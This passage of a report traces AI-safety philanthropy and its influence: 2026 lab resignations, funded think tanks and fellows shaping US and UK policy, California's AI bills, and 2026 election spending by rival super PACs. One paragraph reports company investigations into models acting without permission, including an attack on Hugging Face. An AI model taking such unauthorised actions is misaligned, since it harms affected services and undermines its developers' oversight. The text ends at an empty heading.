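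Few critics of Anthropic have put the case against it more strongly. However, one reader pointed out that although many of its employees seemed to agree with such statements, the statements did not appear to guide the company's lobbying. Anthropic can let a philosopher publish his views on his own website while telling legislators something else.

Carlsmith thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would. Readers asked when that would be, and one quoted an interview in which Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, had answered a similar question. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. It might frighten governments and rivals into acting, or they might laugh and carry on.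 This is sensible, but it gives outsiders no clear standard to hold a company to, since managers under commercial pressure can always judge that a pause would accomplish nothing.

### The resignations of 2026 and Bengio's appeal

By the following summer, many lab employees were saying similar things publicly. In July 2026 more than 1,300 of them signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, saying "Neither company is acting responsibly."

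Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were trying to win the race because they believed no competitor would be as careful. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) noted that two of Coxon's colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly confirmed some of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everybody within ten years above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

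The people who left the labs and the people who stayed largely agree about the danger but disagree about what one person should do about it. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described the dilemma his former colleagues feel. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He had come to think that governments would not restrain the labs while nobody outside could see inside them, and he wanted to work on independent checks.

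David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

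A few days later Yoshua Bengio, whose Montreal laboratory had been one of Open Philanthropy's larger academic grantees, addressed the researchers he had trained. He wrote in Transformer that anybody who truly prioritised safety should leave the frontier companies (Bengio 2026). He granted that there were real reasons to stay, above all better access to information and resources. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved, and he asked readers whether they were doing the same.

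Bengio was also recruiting, for LawZero, a non-profit he had founded in 2025 that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers that it lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio's interest in recruiting doesn't make him wrong, and the funding strengthens his argument in one respect, because researchers who leave a lab now have somewhere well funded to go. Carlsmith would presumably reply that somebody still has to make the labs' own models safe, since those are the ones people use.

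### Have insiders changed what labs do?

The ideal evidence would be a dated objection from staff, followed by a decision that cost the company money and has no other explanation, but no public case quite fits that description.

Departing employees brought about the clearest change in company policy. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who cared about AI risk, had refused to sign. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and released former staff from the agreements. The change mattered for later whistleblowers, but it took press exposure to achieve and did not affect how OpenAI built AI.

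Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training in 2026, partly in response to growing concern among employees. The companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had acted without permission, including the attack on Hugging Face, and such incidents might have led any company to pause. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. In September it scrapped a model called Astra 6.1, though it isn't known whether staff objections played a part.

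Anthropic's later delay is probably the best candidate. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. The week before, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe arguments inside both companies over whether to release new models, or even train them. Worried staff may well have helped cause the delay, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September and may have needed no persuading. The benefit also looks small, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

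Other evidence points the opposite way. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He said the team had struggled for months to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three said they feared colleagues would be slower to disagree openly. Mills also found employees who thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were and would choose profit.

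Leike, Korbak and Robinson all worked in safety, where donors and career advisers most wanted people to go. A safety team can write a report or recommend a delay, but somebody else decides whether to launch. Successful interventions are also harder to see than failures, so the public record probably makes insiders look weaker than they are. A researcher who persuades a manager to run another month of tests has no reason to publish an essay about it, and often can't.

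Staff have forced a lab to reverse a major decision at least once, when OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in November 2023. They succeeded because they acted together. Nobody has used that power to stop a launch. Bengio's appeal would have to persuade a large group at once to have a similar effect. A lab can replace people who leave one at a time, and the staff who remain will on average be less worried than those who left. The automated AI development that the July letter's signers wanted to slow would weaken the staff's power further, because a company that needs fewer researchers has less to fear from losing them.

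## Think tanks, fellowships and government advisers

Donors have paid for policy research in Washington and London, for training courses, and for the salaries of people who advise legislators and officials. They did so because a lab can replace worried employees, but it and its competitors have to obey the law. Open Philanthropy started this funding while its leader still thought regulating AI would probably be a mistake.

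### From a warning about regulation to a list of rules

In 2016, Karnofsky warned that regulation might slow down AI systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to think about the misuse of AI, they would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible, which could lead to bad rules. He was willing to fund independent analysts even if they spent years arguing against regulation.

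Karnofsky's comments concerned regulation at that time, so later support for regulation did not contradict them. For several years, Open Philanthropy supported policy researchers more than policies. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written by Muehlhauser for Open Philanthropy, lists grants for research, scholarships, career advice, and training and advice for governments. One of the few specific goals was better methods for showing that an advanced AI system is reliable. Muehlhauser wrote around 2021 that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome.

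ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed the politics of AI, but Karnofsky remained wary of government action. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, published in February 2023, he was still "honestly nervous" about most of the ways governments could get involved. He thought they found it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer made sense, and he feared they would treat AI mainly as a contest with other countries when it might endanger everybody at once. He advised them to hire people who understood the risks, find out how advanced other countries' AI was, fund alignment research, and otherwise keep their options open.

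Less than two months later, Muehlhauser published twelve policy ideas for the US on Open Philanthropy's website. He tentatively favoured licences for developing the most capable models and for assembling large clusters of advanced chips, as well as independent safety tests, compulsory reports of some accidents and near misses, and clearer liability for developers. He also wanted a way to shut down a large computing cluster in an emergency, since as far as he knew most data centres had no off switch. Muehlhauser thought the US generally regulates too much, but he made an exception for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He warned that any of the ideas might do more harm than good.

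Going from "keep your options open" to licences is a big change, but these were two people's personal opinions. Muehlhauser said he spoke for neither Open Philanthropy nor Anthropic, where he was an unpaid board member with no shares. ChatGPT's release alone doesn't explain the timing, because Karnofsky's cautious post came after it. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, FLI's letter calling for a pause followed a week later, and Muehlhauser wrote that many people had begun asking him for policy ideas. That spring, Open Philanthropy announced that Karnofsky was taking three months' leave to research safety standards that could prevent labs from deploying dangerous systems. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* later attributed the change to more capable AI, wider concern among experts and better opportunities for donors.

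### Georgetown's centre and the chip controls

A grant can influence policy by paying for a centre whose researchers study a subject that few officials have time for. Officials read the centre's reports and call with questions. The centre also trains people whom a new administration or a congressional office may want to hire. When the government decides to act, it needs wording quickly and turns to experts it already knows. US tax law allows a charity to do only a little lobbying, but it defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, so advising the White House on an executive order doesn't count. Grant pages can confirm only that the centre was funded. Evidence for the later steps has to come from job histories, drafts and the accounts of people who were there.

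Open Philanthropy's first big policy effort was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Georgetown University opened in 2019. The grant was $55 million over five years, almost ten times the first grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley. The founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research funding agency of the US intelligence services. CSET compiles data on AI investment, computer chips and regulation, and Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) counts this work among the programme's successes.

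In 2021 several people from CSET joined the Biden administration. Matheny took senior technology posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had worked at CSET, became a White House adviser on technology. In October 2022 the administration barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the equipment to make them, without a licence. Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

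The money, research, people and policy are all consistent with each other, but the policy was already moving toward tighter controls on technology sales to China. When CSET was just starting, Trump's first administration had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. CSET's staff probably made the controls better informed and may have hastened them.

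It isn't clear that Open Philanthropy wanted this result. Muehlhauser deliberately left chip export controls off his 2023 list, writing that the existing ones had both pros and cons. Export controls also fit the rivalry between countries that Karnofsky hoped governments would avoid. A donor who builds an independent centre can't choose its conclusions, which is a problem both for critics who think grantees carry out a funder's orders and for donors who expect a particular policy in return.

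The export controls remained after Biden left office, but in a weaker form. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which is well above the limits Biden's officials had set.

### RAND and the executive order of 2023

Matheny left the government in 2022 to run RAND, a large think tank that does most of its research for US government agencies. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on potential risks from advanced AI. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited this figure from the funder's grant pages in a 2024 letter to Matheny. The grant money was less than 5% of RAND's annual revenue, but probably a much larger share of its spending on AI policy.

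On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies that needed no vote in Congress and that any later president could cancel. Section 4 applied to companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any public model was then known to have used. These companies had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and its results in safety tests.

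RAND's work on Biden's AI executive order is the clearest case of a funded group influencing AI policy. The week before Biden signed it, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and the upcoming executive action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In December, Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order.

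RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described its role more modestly, as making initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has also said that Matheny himself had no role in writing the order. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), Hiday defends the work as part of RAND's mission to study important topics and share the results. An AI researcher disagreed, telling Politico, in a remark that Liberty Nation repeated, that helping officials write down their own priorities is technical assistance, but that being the first to recommend the key provisions makes RAND an "influence operation".

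In both accounts, RAND proposed text that the White House used. The White House would very likely have required some similar form of reporting without RAND. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper whose authors came from policy groups and several AI companies, had already called for registration and reporting by developers of the most capable models, along with safety standards and ways to enforce them. The same month, leading labs promised the White House that they would test their models before release. RAND more plausibly determined details such as which companies had to report and what they had to include.

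Cruz also argued that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's centre on technology and security, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. The drafts are better evidence, because someone who is helping to write an order can easily recommend things he knows are already in it.

Cruz's letter is unreliable in other places. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, though most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and he treated safety testing as a scheme to control speech. He also described Matheny as a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, but Matheny had resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz was still right to be bothered, because Matheny had been a trustee while his staff were drafting rules that Anthropic would have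 to follow.

Two RAND researchers warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and advised Congress to pass more permanent legislation. Congress didn't, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Some of it survived. The government's AI Safety Institute, which Christiano had joined as head of safety, continued under a new name, and California borrowed the 10²⁶ threshold for its own law on frontier models.

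In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's own advisers were close to adopting many of the Biden-era measures they had criticised. Two weeks later Trump backed off the executive order. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes much of this to lobbying by David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, although many of Trump's supporters favour regulation. Years of philanthropy had helped make these measures available to officials in both parties, but hadn't given anyone the power to get the order signed over the objections of the industry's richest men.

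### Horizon's fellows in Congress

While RAND's staff advised the government from outside, Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside it. It first ran its own fellowship. Its grant page lists fellows from 2022 and their hosts, including the Pentagon's policy office, the health department and the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit led by the former CSET researcher Remco Zwetsloot, then took over. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy spent nearly $3 million on the first group of fellows.

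Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find placements of one or two years. Through these placements, offices that can't afford an AI specialist get one free. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes the program as a response to policymakers' struggle to keep up with technology, as happened with social media.

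In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI, and his three main allies, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 makes it legal for non-profits to pay such salaries.

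Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher quoted in The New American's account of the report, criticised licensing, which can protect big companies from rivals that can't afford to comply. Other critics feared that fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules on the harm AI was already doing. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that his organisation was separate from Horizon.

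Levine's reply was technically correct, but Horizon could hardly have started without Open Philanthropy, and fellows who want a career in the field know that Open Philanthropy funds most of it. The charge of conflict of interest also had some basis, because Moskovitz held Anthropic shares and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

The charge of secrecy, Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", is weaker because both Open Philanthropy and Horizon had published fellows' names. Politico put the names together and showed how many of the important offices had fellows, which a voter, or even another senator, would have been unlikely to do.

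The arrangement was not unusual. Scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since the 1970s. A closer comparison is Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's earlier philanthropy. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), citing an earlier Politico report, recounts that Schmidt Futures indirectly paid a man who became chief of staff of the White House science office. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies.

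It is well documented where the fellows worked, but not what they changed. No one has published a draft that a fellow altered or an amendment that a fellow wrote. Blumenthal's licensing plan, which Congress has not passed, could have arisen without a fellow, because Altman had publicly asked senators for licences that May. Horizon's own best statistic, which Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* repeats, is that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. That is impressive evidence of a career pipeline, but weak evidence of an effect on policy.

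Donors can also fund training for a legislator's existing staff. Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, $2,023,322 over two years to train congressional aides and other policymakers in AI. The aides stay on the public payroll, which avoids most of the objections to Horizon, though the donor still has some influence over what they learn.

### The British route

In Britain, Open Philanthropy supported the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the team that had left FHI. In 2023 GovAI surveyed AI experts on how the companies building the most capable models should manage risks, and found wide agreement on a range of measures. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, the results circulated widely among British and EU policymakers.

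Circulation is weak evidence of influence, and GovAI is describing its own success. Career moves are better evidence. Rishi Sunak's government held an international summit on AI safety that November and created an AI Safety Institute to test new models. Jade Leung, a co-founder of GovAI who had since worked at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, gave Open Philanthropy's grantees some credit for both the summit and Biden's executive order.

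The British institute has lasted better than the American order. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, and later changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. The institute had become a government body with a budget and technical staff, and neither major party had campaigned against it. Donors also sought ties to the new government. Open Philanthropy gave the Tony Blair Institute, the think tank of the former Labour prime minister, $636,000 over two years for papers, roundtables and policy briefings on AI. The grant bought access to people who knew ministers, but it is not known whether it changed any decisions.

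### Why the donor's name matters

A think tank's donors affect who will listen to it, whereas a malaria charity can buy the same nets with anybody's money. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving's staff said that money is therefore "less fungible" (less interchangeable) in policy work. A conservative group is more persuasive to conservatives if its donors are recognisably conservative, and a group working on EU law is better off with European donors.

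Moskovitz gave $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump. That gives a Republican official an easy reason to stop reading a report on AI risk, however good it is, if they learn that Moskovitz's foundation paid for it.

Coefficient Giving's staff said that some conservative groups that might do influential work on AI were not a good fit for Good Ventures. This issue was already contentious. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, tried to clear up misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy funded. A reader noticed that he had not said whether Good Ventures would pay for right-of-centre policy work, and took the omission as a sign that it wouldn't.

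Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one donor, so money from other donors lets them accept more from Good Ventures. If a group limits Good Ventures to half its income, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more dollar from Good Ventures, which is the figure Coefficient Giving's staff gave. If the limit is one third, each outside dollar lets it accept only 50 cents more. The staff estimated that, for this and other reasons, they could usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next one Good Ventures would make.

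That estimate comes from people who were trying to recruit donors, but the basic argument is right, and critics of hidden influence should mostly welcome it. A group with six real donors can risk annoying one of them. But Coefficient Giving's staff also advise more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and a think tank whose six donors all take the same advice looks more independent than it is. Publishing each donor's grants and who recommended them would deal with this, although some donors would presumably object.

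### The attacks of 2026

Politico's reporting and Cruz's letter concerned particular grants and a particular order, but in September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and others called for slower AI development, the Trump administration attacked the whole movement. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and that Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules which could handicap the US. Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax.

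Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported on a campaign by Trump administration officials to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described a push to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Effective altruism was a convenient target partly because of who its members were. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of them leaned left and about the same share were men, with an average age of 32. Mocking such people is easier than arguing with their worries about AI, which a large part of the public shares. In a Politico poll that Forlini quotes, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She notes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown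 since the campaign began, though alarming news about AI that month could by itself account for that.

In articles for conservative publications, Crozier (2026) pointed to the backers of organisations that warn about AI (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*), and Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated effort to use a network of charities, research groups and political committees to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown (*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*).

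The network's members share funders, friends and former employers, which shows association but doesn't show that anybody directed them. People who hold the same beliefs and take money from the same few donors will often say similar things in the same week. A charge of coordination needs evidence like RAND's drafts, meaning a document or instruction that passed from one party to another and changed what the second one did. It also has to explain why Altman joined the calls for a slowdown less than three years after directors with ties to effective altruism had tried to remove him. Amodei is considered an important figure in the movement's early days but now denies any link to it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

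The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), who helped start the effective altruism movement, replied with its record on global poverty. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, he wrote that its donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, and he mocked a White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families". This is a good defence of effective altruism, but it doesn't help much with the complaint about AI policy, since a donor can save many children from malaria and still have too much influence over an executive order.

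For policy groups, the attacks were an extreme form of the problem that Coefficient Giving's staff had described a year earlier. RAND and Horizon depend on being useful to whoever is in office, and officials who regard a group's main donor as an enemy are unlikely to ask it for a draft. In 2026 Coefficient Giving appointed Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy, to lead its work on US AI policy and its relations with government. He co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes faster scientific and technological progress, and he also oversees Coefficient Giving's fund for economic growth. Officials who think AI safety is a plan to hold America back may find him harder to caricature than an Oxford philosopher, though the money he spends comes from the same donors.

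## Lobbying and election money

A foundation such as Good Ventures can pay a think tank to explain AI risk to a senator, but it cannot spend money on re-electing that senator. US tax law bars charitable money from election campaigns and limits how much can go to lobbying. Donors who wanted to back particular bills and candidates therefore needed other kinds of organisation, and money they had not already given to charity.

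### What each kind of organisation may do

A single donor or family usually funds a private foundation and deducts the gifts from their taxable income. The foundation may not campaign in elections, and it pays a heavy tax on any money it spends on lobbying. It may still give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying.

Most 501(c)(3) organisations are public charities, which draw on more donors than foundations do and may lobby a little. Many choose to have a formula set their limit: 20% of the first $500,000 they spend in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A think tank that spends $1.5 million a year can use $225,000 of it for lobbying. One that spends $17 million reaches the $1 million ceiling, and its limit stays there even if its spending grows. Like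 foundations, charities may not support or oppose candidates.

A 501(c)(4) social welfare group may lobby without limit. It may also campaign if that isn't its main activity, which many lawyers take to mean less than half of its spending. It usually doesn't have to name its donors publicly. A super PAC may spend everything it has on elections, but it has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and may not plan its advertising with a candidate.

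If a donor whose tax rate is 35% gives a dollar to her foundation, it costs her only 65 cents after the deduction. The foundation can pass the dollar to the $1.5 million think tank, which can spend at most 15 cents of it on lobbying if it divides every dollar of its income the same way, and nothing on elections. If she gives the dollar to a 501(c)(4) instead, she gets no deduction, but the group can spend all of it on lobbying. The group can also give some of it to a super PAC, which then lists the group in its filings instead of her. If she gives directly to the super PAC, it can spend the whole dollar on advertisements, and her name appears in the filings. She can also give up to $3,500 per election to the candidate, who pays less for television time than a super PAC does.

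A donor can't take money back out of a foundation to spend on politics, so the $20 million Moskovitz spent against Trump in 2016 had to come from him personally. Companies may give to 501(c)(4) groups and super PACs but not to candidates for Congress. Foreign citizens who don't live permanently in the US may not spend on its elections.

Shareholders can also donate shares to a 501(c)(4), which can usually sell them without the donor paying tax on the gain. This lets people who became rich from AI companies fund politics on a large scale without selling their shares first. The unnamed nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares may or may not be a 501(c)(4), and its legal form determines whether any of those billions can go into elections.

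### California's SB 1047

The first large test of this money was SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (the threshold in Biden's executive order) and more than $100 million to train. Wiener wanted developers to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, such as an attack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules.

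Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop it and lobbied for it. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the 501(c)(4) arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity that had received roughly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI, and Economic Security California Action, which mostly works on incomes and corporate power. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems and might have gained customers from compulsory audits. He gave up his stake in July 2024 after critics pointed this out.

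OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco congresswoman and former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Musk supported it.

In July, Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only with changes, and Wiener made many of them. He dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. The legislature passed the bill comfortably at the end of August.

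Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it applied to the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", and he worried that it might hold back innovation.

A year later to the day, he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, so the threshold was probably not the decisive problem. He may have changed his mind because of a report by a group of experts he appointed after the veto, but a simpler explanation is that SB 53 requires much less of developers. Large developers have to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Wiener had taken out the duty of care, the audits and the shutdown requirement, which had worried the industry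 most. Anthropic, which was already publishing a framework, endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

Donors had helped get a strict bill through the legislature of the state where most of the labs are based, and then a mild one into law. That is a good return on the grants. But the law kept mostly the disclosure requirements, and a developer can comply by publishing a weak safety plan and following it.

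### Two networks and their donors

In August 2025, donors allied with AI companies, including the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, to push for light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First, followed within months to push for stronger safeguards. Its leader is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman.

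Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. By mid-2026 the main super PAC had given $10 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Think Big then paid for advertisements. Some of the network's money is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group thinks this broke disclosure rules.

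Public First is a network centred on Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and one for both parties. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and had raised its total to $40 million by November. The company barred the group from spending the money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network, and some Anthropic researchers gave to its super PACs.

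Anthropic's condition matters less than it seems, because a dollar that pays for public education frees another donor's dollar for a super PAC. The donation may even increase what Public First Action can spend on campaigns. If the group has to keep political spending below half of its total, spending $40 million on education allows it to spend almost $40 million on politics. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intended this, but a company that wanted to stay out of elections could have given to a charity instead.

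Other safety-minded donors formed their own groups. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, funded You Can Push Back. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded Dream NYC. Guardrails Alliance combined money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together grew out of Democratic politics. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) classes the last two as populists, because they object mainly to who controls AI and want to make it embarrassing for candidates to take the industry's money. Much of these two groups' money therefore falls outside AI risk philanthropy, though most counts put it on the "safety" side.

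In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, Axios, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. One donor was Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. He had watched crypto companies frighten candidates in 2024 and didn't want AI companies to do the same. He gave to members of both parties who seemed willing to take AI's risks seriously.

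| | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Largest known gifts | $25 million each from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | $40 million from Anthropic, not for elections |
| Raised, by its own account | over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spent on the House primary in Manhattan | over $8.1 million | about $15 million |
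| Spent by all AI super PACs on each side, to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million, including the populists |

The last row comes from Gage, who used a tracker run by the publication Transformer. Molly White, a writer who follows the technology industry's political spending, used the same kind of filings and counted a higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million of it helping Democrats (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). The two counts don't include exactly the same committees. Both leave out state elections, where super PACs on both sides have also been active (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

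The industry's side spent far less than the total it had announced. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). After the election they had just over $20 million left. Super PAC advertising for and against candidates accounts for only about a fifth of that $140 million. The rest presumably includes staff, general advertising and pledges that were never paid. Brockman, for example, cancelled a second $25 million pledge after OpenAI's employees revolted.

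In a single election, the donors' political allies on the safety side reached $44.4 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on its 2025 call for technical research. Donors had taken a decade to build up to research funding on that scale.

### One primary in Manhattan

The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where the winner was almost certain to go to Congress. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Opponents argued in an early advertisement that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules (WYSU, 2026). In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. The table uses slightly higher figures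 from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat Bores, and Public First had spent nearly twice as much trying to elect him. Both candidates supported regulation, so the spending probably had little effect on how the district's representative would vote on AI in Congress.

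Both sides were also sending a message to members of Congress. A legislator considering an AI bill could see that it might bring $8 million in attacks, but also that somebody might spend $15 million defending her. If Public First had stayed out, Bores's defeat would have looked like a clear warning, and its spending makes more sense as a way to weaken that warning than as an attempt to win one seat. Bores told Sledge that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which may be true, though a losing candidate would want to believe it.

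### What the money achieved in November

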